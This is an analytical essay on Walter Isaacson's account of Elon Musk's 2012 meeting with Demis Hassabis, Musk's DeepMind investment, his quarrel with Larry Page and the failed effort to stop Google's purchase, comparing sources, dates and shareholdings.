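# Walter Isaacson's "Elon Musk" on Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and the Google acquisition

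## What the book says and how Isaacson came to write it

*Elon Musk* is Walter Isaacson's biography of the man who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla. Simon & Schuster published it on 12 September 2023. A short passage describes how Musk met Demis Hassabis, a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, in 2012, came to fear AI, invested in Hassabis's company DeepMind, and then failed to keep Google from buying it. Isaacson told Quartz that this failure "is why Musk starts OpenAI", the laboratory that later made ChatGPT.

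Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2010, and Google has owned it since 2014. DeepMind's stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. The fear in Isaacson's story is mostly of superintelligence, the step after AGI, in which AI far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he became chairman of Google DeepMind, as the company is now known, and chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. The story also involves Larry Page, who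 co-founded Google and was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind, and Luke Nosek, a friend of Musk's who co-founded the payments company PayPal, into which Musk had merged a start-up of his own.

### The story as Isaacson tells it

The episode is in chapter 40 of the book's 95 chapters, which covers AI and the origins of OpenAI between 2012 and 2015. Six days before the book was published, Time magazine ran Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), which he adapted from the book. The excerpt covers everything from the first meeting to the aftermath of the sale in nine paragraphs and fewer than 500 words, while the biography has about 670 pages. The excerpt gives the following account.

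Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012. They liked each other at once, and Hassabis visited him at SpaceX's factory, where they talked in the canteen above the assembly lines. Musk explained that he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness might survive a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, because machines could become superintelligent and might even decide to get rid of people. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, then decided Hassabis might be right. He promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

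A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to Page. They had been friends for more than ten years, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, where he would bring up the dangers of AI late at night. Page was dismissive. At Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013, they had a serious argument about it. Musk thought that AI without safeguards might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light that nobody should let go out. Page found this sentimental, and when he called Musk a "specist" (more usually "speciesist"), someone who favours their own species, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

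At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis over Skype. Musk told him that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". They failed, and Google's purchase became public in January 2014. Page at first agreed to set up an outside board to oversee the technology, which Isaacson calls a "safety council", with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Musk concluded that the board was "basically bullsh-t" (Time's spelling), and he began holding his own dinners on how to counter Google and make AI safe.

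### Two years at Musk's side

Isaacson had edited Time, run CNN and written biographies of Henry Kissinger, Benjamin Franklin, Albert Einstein, Steve Jobs, Leonardo da Vinci and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna before he wrote about Musk. He is a professor of history at Tulane University. Speaking to The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. (2023), he described how the book began. Antonio Gracias, an investor and old friend of Musk's, arranged a phone call between the two men, which lasted an hour and a half. Isaacson asked to spend one week a month with Musk for two years, with access to every meeting. He also said that Musk would have no control over the book and could not read it in advance. Musk said OK, in a monotone, and announced the biography on Twitter before Isaacson had told his publisher.

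Isaacson said Musk kept to their agreement and excluded him only from highly classified discussions. He told The Economic Club of New York (2023) that he had asked for so much access because he didn't want to base the book on just five, ten or twenty interviews. He talked to Musk's friends and to people who had reason to dislike Musk, including Parag Agrawal, the Twitter chief executive whom Musk fired when he took over the company.

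This kind of access is most useful for events Isaacson witnessed himself. In the Time excerpt, he describes how Musk asked him to come to Austin in March 2023 and told him to leave his phone in the house. On the patio, Musk talked about whether anyone could make AI safe and fell into one of his long silences. Isaacson was not in the SpaceX canteen in 2012, at the Napa party, or in the closet, so for those scenes he relied on documents and on what people could remember, or chose to tell him, about a decade later.

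### Whose words are they?

Isaacson lists sources at the back of the book, but he groups them in a way that makes single sentences hard to trace. For her review in The Verge, *How the Elon Musk biography exposes Walter Isaacson* (2023), Elizabeth Lopatto went through the entries for his passage on Ukraine. She found interviews with Musk and two of his associates, emails, text messages that Musk had supplied, and news articles, but could not tell where one of the most striking sentences had come from. The wording of the DeepMind story gives some clues to its sources.

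Isaacson quotes Hassabis directly in only one sentence of the scene, in which Hassabis recalls that he and Musk "hit it off right away" and that he went to visit the rocket factory. Isaacson introduces the quotation with "Hassabis says". Elsewhere in the Time excerpt, he uses the present tense when Musk looks back on events and the past tense for dialogue inside a scene, so the line very probably comes from an interview with Hassabis. But the quotation ends before the canteen conversation, and the warning about AI, which gives the scene its importance, appears only in Isaacson's paraphrase. Either Hassabis, in the same interview, or Musk may have supplied it, and the two men's other accounts of that conversation differ in some respects.

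Isaacson presents Musk's "pro-human" retort and his plea about Larry as dialogue within scenes, and does not say who remembered them. Guests at the party could have overheard the retort, but only Musk, Nosek and Hassabis were on the call where Musk made the plea.

Everything else is plain narration, and a surprising amount of it describes what people were thinking. Hassabis could have noticed that Musk went quiet for a minute, but only Musk could know that he was weighing the danger, or that he invested to monitor the company rather than, say, to make money. His dismay at the news of the sale and his low opinion of the safety board must also come from him, directly or second-hand. Records or other guests could confirm the $5 million and the list of people at the board's meeting, though.

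The book's sourcing is weakest for Page's side of the disagreement. Isaacson writes that Page "considered that sentimental nonsense" but doesn't say how he knew Page's opinion. The only word he attributes to Page in quotation marks is "specist". *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023), which drew on the full book, described the disagreement as something Musk had explained to Isaacson. The book also quotes Musk on how the friendship ended. Musk said Page "felt betrayed" when Musk recruited the scientist Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI. Musk's answer was that Page had been "so cavalier about AI safety" that somebody had to provide a counterweight. He used nearly the same language about Page on CNBC and Fox News in 2023. The obvious reading is that Page's side of the story comes from Musk, who had fallen out with him. It could still be true, and at least the sleepovers have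 support from both men, since Page had told an earlier biographer, Ashlee Vance, about Musk asking to stay the night.

The canteen scene also fits awkwardly with what Isaacson said while promoting the book. He told The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. that Musk came out of college with three missions, and that one of them, the result of reading too much Isaac Asimov, was to keep AI from harming humanity. In the excerpt, Hassabis has to add AI to Musk's list in 2012, and the idea gives Musk pause. Perhaps an old worry from science fiction became a practical one that day, but if Musk already had this mission in the 1990s, Hassabis had less to reveal to him.

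### The Starlink correction

A mistake elsewhere in the book helps show how Isaacson handles events he did not see. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, after the Russian invasion of 2022. Isaacson wrote that one night that September, Musk "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" near the coast of Crimea. In Isaacson's account, Ukrainian drone submarines on their way to attack the Russian fleet then lost their connection and washed ashore.

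Musk denied the book's passage about Starlink and Crimea before the book went on sale. Darcy reported for CNN, in *An explosive Elon Musk biography is just hitting shelves*, that Musk wrote that Starlink had never been active over Crimea and that he had turned down an emergency request to switch it on. Isaacson posted a correction that followed Musk's version. The Washington Post, which had printed the passage, also corrected it, but wrote that Musk had "already disabled" the coverage before the attack began. Simon & Schuster promised to fix later editions.

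The Starlink error began with a phone call from Musk, which Isaacson took under the bleachers at a high-school football game in New Orleans. Musk kept repeating that he was not going to allow the attack. Isaacson thought Musk had just made that decision, and later told New York Magazine that he had "misinterpreted him that night", a remark repeated in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson had turned an ambiguous comment into a decision with a date and an order to engineers. The DeepMind passage contains similar sentences, such as the one in which Musk thinks for a minute, makes up his mind and invests. Isaacson made the Starlink error about a call he had taken himself that night, without the ten-year gap between the DeepMind events and his account of them.

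Isaacson's correction, like his original account, relied on Musk's word. Lopatto pointed out in The Verge that Isaacson could have interviewed more Ukrainians, or American military officials, and that he changed his story because Musk had changed his. Isaacson was fairly relaxed about it. He told the Washington club that Musk had the power that night to make the attack succeed or fail, whichever version was right. The media critic Kennedy, in *Isaacson's screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book*, agreed that Musk was conducting his own foreign policy in either case, and for that reason thought the mistake hurt Isaacson more than Musk. According to Semafor (2025), Reuters later found that Musk had ordered a Starlink cut over other parts of Ukraine that same month, during a counteroffensive. SpaceX disputed the finding, which concerns a separate event and so does not support what Isaacson wrote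 about Crimea.

### Defenders and critics

Reviewers who liked the book mostly praised it as a portrait. Kirkus Reviews' *Elon Musk* gave it a star and called it "warts-and-all", with the warts "nearly beyond counting". The reviewer in Air Mail's *Daddy Issues* knew about the Starlink correction and still found the biography "remarkably vivid and revealing". Others had mixed views. Platformer's *Nine wild details from the new Elon Musk biography* described Isaacson's view of the Twitter story as in some ways "much closer to Musk's" than its writer's own, but added that readers looking for evidence of Musk's failures at Twitter would find it.

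The hostile reviews focused on whether Isaacson had checked his material. Some critics accused him of access journalism, as The Drift recalled, meaning that he had given up his scepticism in return for closeness to Musk. Lopatto's complaint was the most specific. Near the start of the book, Isaacson describes a wilderness camp from Musk's childhood where "every few years, one of the kids would die", but his notes cite no schoolmate or news report to support this. She concluded that the book had two unreliable narrators, Musk and Isaacson.

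At The Economic Club of New York, Isaacson answered this sort of criticism by saying "I'm the storyteller", meaning that he gives readers all the facts and lets them decide what to make of them. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that he should have condemned Musk more, but it doesn't answer Lopatto's objection that some of the facts are only Musk's word. The praise for Isaacson's candour doesn't answer it either, since a biographer can be frank about a man's temper and still take his anecdotes on trust.

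Lopatto thought Isaacson had accepted Musk's vision of AI wholesale. But Isaacson told Quartz that Musk's apocalyptic view of AI was "maybe" a little overdramatised, though he thought AI could become a problem and supported Musk's call for a regulator. He expresses little of that doubt in the DeepMind story. He does write there that Musk raised the subject with Page "almost obsessively", but he calls Page "dismissive".

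## The 2012 conversation at SpaceX and Musk's investment

Six years before the biography, New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd opened a Vanity Fair article with the conversation in SpaceX's canteen. Bill Taylor reprinted the passage for the magazine Financial Advisor. In Dowd's account, Musk tells Hassabis that colonising other planets is the most important project in the world. Hassabis replies that his own project, developing superintelligence, is the most important. Musk says this is one reason people need Mars, as a bolt-hole if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis is amused and says AI would follow them there.

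Isaacson portrays Musk as less prepared than Dowd does. In the Time excerpt, Musk's reasons for going to Mars don't include AI until Hassabis brings it up, and Musk then says nothing for almost a minute, whereas in Dowd's article he replies quickly.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), published in the New York Times three months after the book came out, gives a third version. In it, Musk wants to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis says the plan will work as long as superintelligent machines don't follow people to Mars and destroy humanity there too. Musk is speechless, because he "hadn't thought about that particular danger". The mention of overpopulation is odd, since Musk complained to Isaacson in 2023 that people were having too few children.

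### Who warned whom

The three versions agree on the place and on Musk's plans for Mars, and in all three Hassabis brought up superintelligence. They differ on who first called it dangerous. It was Musk in Dowd's version and Hassabis in the other two.

The accounts also disagree about how much of this was news to Musk. In Dowd's, he has already made AI part of his case for Mars, while in Isaacson's he has to stop and think about whether AI is a threat at all. In the Times, the "particular danger" is only that machines might come after the colonists, and Musk could have missed that even if he had worried for years about AI on Earth.

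The line about AI reaching Mars is not in the Time excerpt. Isaacson is unlikely to have cut the scene's best line when he adapted it for a magazine, so the book probably lacks it too. Other people keep telling it, though, including Peter Thiel, another PayPal co-founder. Thiel runs Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that was DeepMind's first major investor. He recounted what he called "the rough conversation" in a June 2025 New York Times interview, quoted in New Savanna (2025). In his version, Musk and Hassabis boasted about their projects, Hassabis said "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk "went quiet". There is no evidence that Thiel was in the canteen, so he presumably heard the story from Musk or Hassabis.

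By 2026 the versions had started to merge. In the timeline in R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Hassabis says that AI could destroy the Mars colony too. Musk is then silent for a full minute (Isaacson wrote "almost a minute") and invests $5 million, the same amount Isaacson gives. This looks like a blend of published accounts rather than new testimony, though it may well be how it happened.

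Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, the filing that began his first lawsuit against OpenAI, also gave an account of the conversation. He stated that he and Hassabis discussed the greatest threats facing society, that Hassabis stressed the dangers of AI, and that Musk became "increasingly concerned" afterwards. The account doesn't mention Mars. Musk concedes that the warning came from Hassabis, which would be good evidence for Isaacson's order of events if the account were independent, but his lawyers seem to have worked from Isaacson. They put quotation marks around a phrase about Musk "hosting his own series of dinner discussions", which is Isaacson's narration in the Time excerpt, and copied a stray hyphen from it. So the filing mostly shows that Musk was content with Isaacson's version.

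Hassabis needed investors, so he had a practical reason to say something memorable that day. He told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel in 2010 and had planned to use chess as his "hook". Two years later he met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund and got a tour of SpaceX. A warning that AI could ruin the Mars plan was a good hook for Musk, and it was probably also sincere. Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had said that human extinction would probably occur and that technology would likely play a part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with a following among people who feared AI, had introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

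Most likely, Hassabis brought up both superintelligence and its dangers, Musk already knew the general worry, and the remark about Mars silenced him. Isaacson told an audience in Washington that Musk left college wanting to protect humanity from AI, which supports the second point. The Times and Thiel both say Musk fell silent after the Mars remark, and only Isaacson says he did so after the mere mention of AI. But all these accounts probably go back to the same two men, who by 2023 had had a decade to refine the story.

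### Would AI follow people to Mars?

Musk's case for Mars works like an insurance policy, and he still describes it that way. In court in April 2026 he called SpaceX "life insurance for life as we know it", according to Fortune (2026). The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Some disasters could kill everyone on a planet.
2. Many of these, such as an asteroid strike, would affect only one planet.
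3. If people live on two planets, and each settlement can survive without the other, then a disaster of this kind leaves one of them alive.
4. So a second planet makes extinction much less likely.

A second planet lowers the risk of extinction because disasters on the two planets are independent. If each planet has a 1 in 100 chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone there, the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 with one planet and 1 in 10,000 with two, since both would have to be hit. The third step is harder than it sounds, because a colony that needed spare parts or medicine from Earth would last only a few years after a disaster there.

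Hassabis disputed the second step, because a superintelligent AI that wanted to get rid of people could follow them to Mars. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone on Earth is again 1 in 100. If the AI is then certain to follow the survivors, the chance of extinction is still 1 in 100. If it follows them half the time, the chance falls to 1 in 200, which is far less protection than Mars offers against asteroids.

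AI could reach Mars without building its own rocket, because software can be sent by radio, and a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to get there. More likely, the colonists would take AI with them, since they would need computers and robots to survive. In the Time excerpt, Isaacson names the surface of Mars as one of the places where advanced AI should be able to work, and describes how Tesla's data could help train it. Mars might not protect people from war either, because two settlements with rockets could fight each other.

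Musk's answer, as Dowd reported it in 2017, was that "there are scenarios where A.I. wouldn't follow", but she didn't say what they were. Some are easy to imagine. An AI might kill people on Earth as a side effect of pursuing a goal that didn't involve Mars. Or people might use a fairly limited AI to start a war or design a disease, and the collapse that followed could shut down the power stations and chip factories the AI depended on. A self-sufficient colony would help in cases like these.

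But these are mostly cases of weak or short-lived AI, and Hassabis described superintelligence. A machine able to defeat all of humanity on Earth could probably reach Mars easily, since SpaceX expects to get there with human engineers. It would also have a motive, because the survivors could build a rival AI or try to retake Earth. Even an AI that didn't care about people might eventually want Mars's materials. So Musk is right that Mars would help in some AI disasters, but it would help least in the ones he feared most. Mars could still help against asteroids, and in the Times version Hassabis grants that the plan would otherwise work.

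It isn't clear that Hassabis changed Musk's mind. *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (Dowd, July 2014) described Musk's fear of robots that "could chase us off the Earth and up to Mars", although the phrasing may be hers. Yet in March 2023, on the patio in Austin, Musk told Isaacson that "Getting to Mars is now far more pressing". Isaacson took him to be wondering whether there was time to build a colony before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. That is the same bolt-hole argument Musk makes in Dowd's account of the canteen conversation, eleven years after Hassabis is supposed to have refuted it. This makes her account of what Musk said there more believable.

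Thiel thinks it took Musk until 2024 to absorb Hassabis's point, but his version of it differs from Hassabis's, which was about extinction. UnHerd (2025) quoted Thiel as saying that Musk came to believe "the socialist US government, the woke AI would follow you to Mars". This is a worry about colonists bringing Earth's politics with them, and Thiel used it to explain why Musk went into politics.

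### About three per cent of DeepMind

Isaacson writes that Musk "promptly invested $5 million". According to Metz and colleagues, Thiel and Founders Fund agreed in 2010 to invest £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. Musk's investment was more than twice as large, but it bought a far smaller share of the company.

Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reported the shareholdings from a return that DeepMind filed with Companies House, Britain's company register. The percentages below are calculated from the reported total of 16,406,358 shares.

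| Shareholder | Shares | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk (through a trust) | 505,051 | 3.1% |

Thiel's fund owned more shares than any one founder, but fewer than the three founders combined. It had almost nine times as many shares as Musk, probably mainly because it bought early, when they were cheap. It may also have put in more money later.

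The filing is consistent with Isaacson's $5 million but doesn't prove it. At $9.90 a share, Musk's holding comes to $5,000,005, which is close enough to look deliberate. However, £500,000 at 99 pence a share would give the same number of shares. At the $600 million that Pulse gives for the sale to Google, his shares were worth about $18 million, more than three times his investment if the $5 million is right.

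"Promptly" is more doubtful. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists no new shares between 12 March 2012 and 28 March 2013. Unless the canteen conversation happened in the first weeks of 2012, Musk either got his shares the following year or bought them from an existing shareholder. He could have promised the money straight away and waited for the paperwork. But Isaacson, who has Musk invest after a minute of silence, may again have compressed a slower process into a single decision.

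Musk explained why he invested on CNBC in June 2014, five months after Google's purchase became public. He said he was not trying to make money but liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI, as quoted in a 2017 Fortune article on Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He mentioned the *Terminator* films and said there were "some scary outcomes" that people should try to avoid.

Musk described the investment as a way of watching AI nine years before Isaacson did, so the biographer didn't invent the motive. But the explanation is Musk's own, and he gave it after the sale. In the Times version, Musk wanted to be "closer to the creation of this technology", which could mean taking part as well as watching. Metz and colleagues add that he broke his own informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run. That suggests DeepMind was a special case for him, though ambition would explain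 the exception about as well as fear.

How much Musk could learn about DeepMind with a 3 per cent stake would have depended on his contract. Investors can usually get progress reports, demonstrations and conversations with the founders, while the public could see little beyond the brief accounts that British law allows small companies to file. Directors see the most, since they receive the board's papers and vote on its decisions. No account of the investment mentions a board seat for Musk, but his friend Luke Nosek had one on behalf of Founders Fund. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* also records the appointment of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was worried about the dangers of AI. Tallinn says in the online discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund ended up with only about 1 per cent of the company. If Musk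 mainly wanted to monitor DeepMind, a board seat like Tallinn's would have served him better than a larger shareholding.

Musk's minority stake gave him almost no power to act on what he saw. He couldn't choose DeepMind's research, slow it down or decide who would own the results. British law generally lets shareholders with 5 per cent of the votes demand a general meeting, and those with more than 25 per cent block changes to a company's constitution. Musk's stake was below both thresholds, while Founders Fund's was above them. A DeepMind spokesperson said in the Pulse report that the founders always held a majority on the board, so even Founders Fund could not outvote them there. Musk lost his view as an investor when Google bought all of DeepMind, including his shares.

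### How Larry Page heard about DeepMind

Isaacson writes that Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page a few weeks after the canteen conversation. He then turns immediately to Musk and Page's arguments about AI, and does not suggest that Musk's description had anything to do with Google's purchase.

Sebastian Mallaby connects Musk's investment to Google's purchase of DeepMind in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis. As a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong summarizes it, Musk bragged to Page about his investment, which possibly played an important part in prompting Google to buy the company. Musk later tried to stop the sale.

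Metz and colleagues attribute Page's interest in DeepMind to its technology. The company had built a system that learned to play Atari games such as Space Invaders and Breakout. Page saw a demonstration and "wanted in". Metz and colleagues don't say who arranged the demonstration or how Page had heard of the company.

These accounts are compatible. A friend's recommendation could have led Page to look at an obscure London start-up, and the demonstration could have persuaded him to buy it. The dates give Mallaby some support. Three people told the Times that Google and Facebook were already pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012, within a year of Musk's conversation with Hassabis, whereas DeepMind did not publish its Atari results until December 2013. Page could have seen the system privately before then. The timing of the bragging is a small problem, because if Musk got his shares only in 2013,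 he had no completed investment to brag about a few weeks after meeting Hassabis, though he may already have committed the money.

Google had other ways of finding out about DeepMind, however. Late in 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, auctioned his services and those of two of his students. DeepMind took part but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hinton, who then went to work for Google, also owned 13,126 shares in DeepMind. A company spending this much on AI researchers would probably have noticed DeepMind without Musk's help. Musk may well have been the first to mention it to Page, but that doesn't mean he caused the sale.

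## Musk's quarrel with Larry Page and the attempt to stop the sale

Musk told Tucker Carlson on Fox News in April 2023 that "the reason OpenAI exists at all" is that he and Larry Page used to be close friends, and he would stay at Page's house and talk with him late at night about AI safety. Thier, who quoted the interview, also reported Musk's claim that Page wanted to build a "digital god" as soon as possible. In Isaacson's book, these talks lead to an argument at a birthday party, and the argument leads Musk to try to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Both events seem to have happened, but the attempt to stop the sale probably came before the argument.

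### What they disagreed about

In Isaacson's account, Musk gives two reasons for protecting humanity that don't fit together very well. The first is that consciousness is rare and precious. Page had a good answer. If a machine could be conscious too, consciousness would survive even if people didn't, and he asked why the machine's kind should be worth any less. The book also raises the possibility that people might one day upload their minds into machines, in a sentence that is missing from the Time excerpt but that a reader copied into his online notes, *Elon Musk by Walter Isaacson*. This possibility makes Page's position sound less indifferent to people, since some of them might live on in the machines.

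Musk's second reason was loyalty to humanity. When Page called him a speciesist, he accepted the label and added, in Time's spelling, "I f-cking like humanity, dude." Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous as a term for giving less weight to an animal's suffering just because the animal isn't human. Page extended the idea to machines. In his view, what a mind is made of shouldn't matter, so favouring people over an equally conscious computer is a prejudice.

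Musk could have given better replies than he did. Nobody knows whether an intelligent machine would be conscious. If it only behaved as though it were, a world of machines without people would have no consciousness left in it, which would be a loss even by Page's standard. Even if the machines were conscious, that wouldn't make it right for them to replace the people who already exist. A stranger's life is worth as much as yours, but that doesn't entitle the stranger to take yours. Page's appeal to evolution doesn't help him much, because evolution favours whatever is good at surviving and reproducing, which needn't be good in any other way.

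Other people at the party heard Page. Metz and colleagues report that he predicted humans would merge with intelligent machines, many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page comes across as harsher in this account than in Isaacson's, because he expects a contest and seems content for people to lose it.

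Max Tegmark, a guest and a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a friendlier account in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quotes him as recalling Page's "passionate" case that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to Tegmark, Page thought that life would have to become digital to spread through the galaxy, and that if people let digital minds go free, the result would almost certainly be good. He also worried that excessive fear of AI would delay these developments. Page's optimism therefore gave him a reason to oppose restraints besides any indifference to humanity's fate.

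The account of Page's side of the argument therefore has better support than Isaacson's book suggests, since the book's version could all have come from Musk. But the account still comes from Musk and his guests. Tegmark's view was closer to Musk's than to Page's, and earlier in 2015 Musk had given $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of AI. Page has said little in public about the argument.

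The two men's views of the future were also closer than the insult implies. Page had predicted that people would merge with machines, and Musk went on to found Neuralink partly because he thought AI would be safer if it were tied closely to human brains. But Musk wanted people to remain in charge of the combination, whereas Page was willing to let the best mind prevail, even if it was a machine.

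### 2013 or 2015?

Isaacson puts the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, put it at a three-day party in Napa for his 44th birthday, in July 2015. In their account, Musk and Page sat down by a fire pit next to a swimming pool after dinner on the first night. Some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to listen as the argument grew heated. Page described his digital utopia in a whisper because he has a condition affecting his vocal cords.

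Isaacson's own book casts doubt on his date. The chapter before the one on AI covers Musk's marriage to the actress Talulah Riley, who organised elaborate parties for him. According to an online chapter summary, *Elon Musk by Walter Isaacson*, that chapter places his 42nd birthday party in Tarrytown, New York, with a Japanese steampunk theme and sumo wrestling. Musk, born in June 1971, turned 42 in June 2013. The Federalist's review of the biography, *New Biography Reveals Elon Musk Might Just Be Crazy Enough To Change* (2023), mentions the same party but gives the theme as Gilbert and Sullivan. Both descriptions would fit if Riley had chosen *The Mikado*, their comic opera set in Japan. Musk threw a 350-pound sumo champion that night and damaged a disc in his neck. Mallaby also puts the June 2013 party in Tarrytown, at a castle.

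Tarrytown is across the country from Napa. Musk may have had two birthday parties that year, but more likely Isaacson, or whoever told him the story, got the place right and the year wrong.

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* is the best evidence that the argument took place in 2015. He writes that he ran into Page in July of that year at a party Musk and Riley gave in Napa, and he describes Page and Musk arguing by the pool. He published this two years after the party and six years before Isaacson's biography, when nobody had much reason to care about the date. Slashdot's summary dates the conversation to 2017, but that is the year Tegmark's book came out.

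The end of the friendship points to 2015 as well. Musk later called the insult "the last straw", according to Metz and colleagues, who report that he and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. Yet in 2014 Page was still telling the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. If Page had delivered the last straw in June 2013, it took a long time to have any effect. (Fortune included the pair in a list of business leaders who were best friends as late as 2016, by which time they had fallen out.)

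Musk has also blamed the break on his recruitment of Sutskever, both in the book and in a deposition in September 2025, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. In this version Page ended the friendship, while "the last straw" suggests that Musk had had enough, though both may be true. The party was in July 2015 and Sutskever's move became public that December, so either explanation fits a quarrel in 2015 much better than one in 2013.

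Musk's 2024 complaint against OpenAI matches Isaacson's order of events, but it is very weak evidence for the date because Musk's lawyers seem to have taken the story from Isaacson. According to Dworetzky's summary of the complaint in *Musk v. Altman*, a report for Bay City News, Musk and Page had a "passionate" exchange, but Musk couldn't divert Page from acquiring DeepMind. The lawyers borrowed from Isaacson elsewhere in the filing, and here they used his adjective, "passionate", his version of the retort about being "pro-human", and his unusual spelling, "specist". However, Musk was at the party and could have corrected the date.

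Musk and Page may have had much the same argument twice. Musk brought the subject up at Page's house all the time, and Page may have called him a speciesist in 2013 as well as in 2015. But the argument in Napa, with the other guests listening, almost certainly took place in 2015.

Isaacson writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to hear at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, which makes the argument with Page the cause. An argument in July 2015 can't have caused Musk to try to stop a sale in 2013, though he may still have had the motive. Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published in May 2015, already described his fear that Page might be naively working on an evil AI that would end mankind. So Musk distrusted Page's judgement before the Napa party, and their talks at Page's house could have been enough to make him want to stop the sale.

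The sale may even have contributed to the quarrel. By July 2015, Google had owned DeepMind for about a year and a half, and Metz and colleagues describe Musk as angry at having lost it. He probably already had a grievance against Page when he sat down at the fire pit, which may be part of why an abstract argument about the future became so personal.

### The call from the closet

Isaacson writes only that Musk and Nosek "tried to put together financing" to stop Google from buying DeepMind. They may have wanted to buy DeepMind themselves, which would have meant competing with Google's offer, put at $650 million by Metz and colleagues. Musk was a billionaire by then, but most of his wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares, so he would have had to borrow against them, sell some or find partners. Or they may have wanted to invest enough for DeepMind to stay independent. That would have been much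 cheaper at first, because the existing shareholders would have kept their shares, but DeepMind would have needed more money before long.

Isaacson doesn't say which it was. He gives no sum or terms, names no other backers, and doesn't quote Nosek, who doesn't seem to have told the story publicly.

In a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Musk "tried to buy DeepMind" in early 2014 and was still bitter a year later that his bid "had been spurned". Isaacson writes that Musk heard of Google's plan at the end of 2013, and the sale became public in late January, so the two biographers are probably describing the same few weeks. The reviewer complains that Mallaby says little about why DeepMind turned Musk down, which is a strange gap if Musk made a serious offer.

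A formal bid would normally have included a price and a letter to DeepMind's directors, and neither appears in these accounts. Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people and described the offers from Google and Facebook, including the conditions DeepMind's founders attached to a sale, but they don't mention an offer from Musk. If someone as famous as Musk had named a price, one of those people would probably have told them.

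It's also hard to see where the money would have come from. Thiel's Founders Fund, DeepMind's largest shareholder, was the obvious source, but the *Book review* reports that Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. The reviewer thinks this made it doubtful that Musk could raise enough, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised huge sums without being owned by a larger company, which few investors would have expected in 2013.

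As a DeepMind director, Nosek should have known about Google's interest, and he may have told Musk about it. But his fund's stake was worth roughly $164 million at the sale price Pulse gave. If he had stopped the deal without finding a buyer at a similar price, his investors would have had to wait for their money and might never have got as much. That would have been a good reason to look for a rival purchase, but it could equally explain why the effort failed.

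If Isaacson is right about when Musk heard of Google's plan, Musk was also about a year late, since the Times's sources said Google was pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. This suggests that his $5 million stake was not a very effective way to monitor the company.

Musk's Skype call with Hassabis from the closet lasted an hour, long enough to discuss money in some detail. But the only sentence Isaacson quotes from it is Musk's plea not to let Page control the future of AI, and he doesn't report Hassabis's answer. Musk was asking Hassabis to distrust the man who was about to become his boss, and nobody has described him offering a practical alternative.

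Musk and Nosek most likely looked for money, hadn't secured enough, and tried to persuade Hassabis to wait or to refuse Google. Mallaby's "tried to buy" may fairly describe what Musk wanted, but "bid" suggests something more definite than the evidence supports.

### Safety or control?

Whether Musk wanted to buy DeepMind or only to fund it affects how we should judge his motives. Buying the company could have let him run it himself, whereas funding it to stay independent would have left Hassabis in charge.

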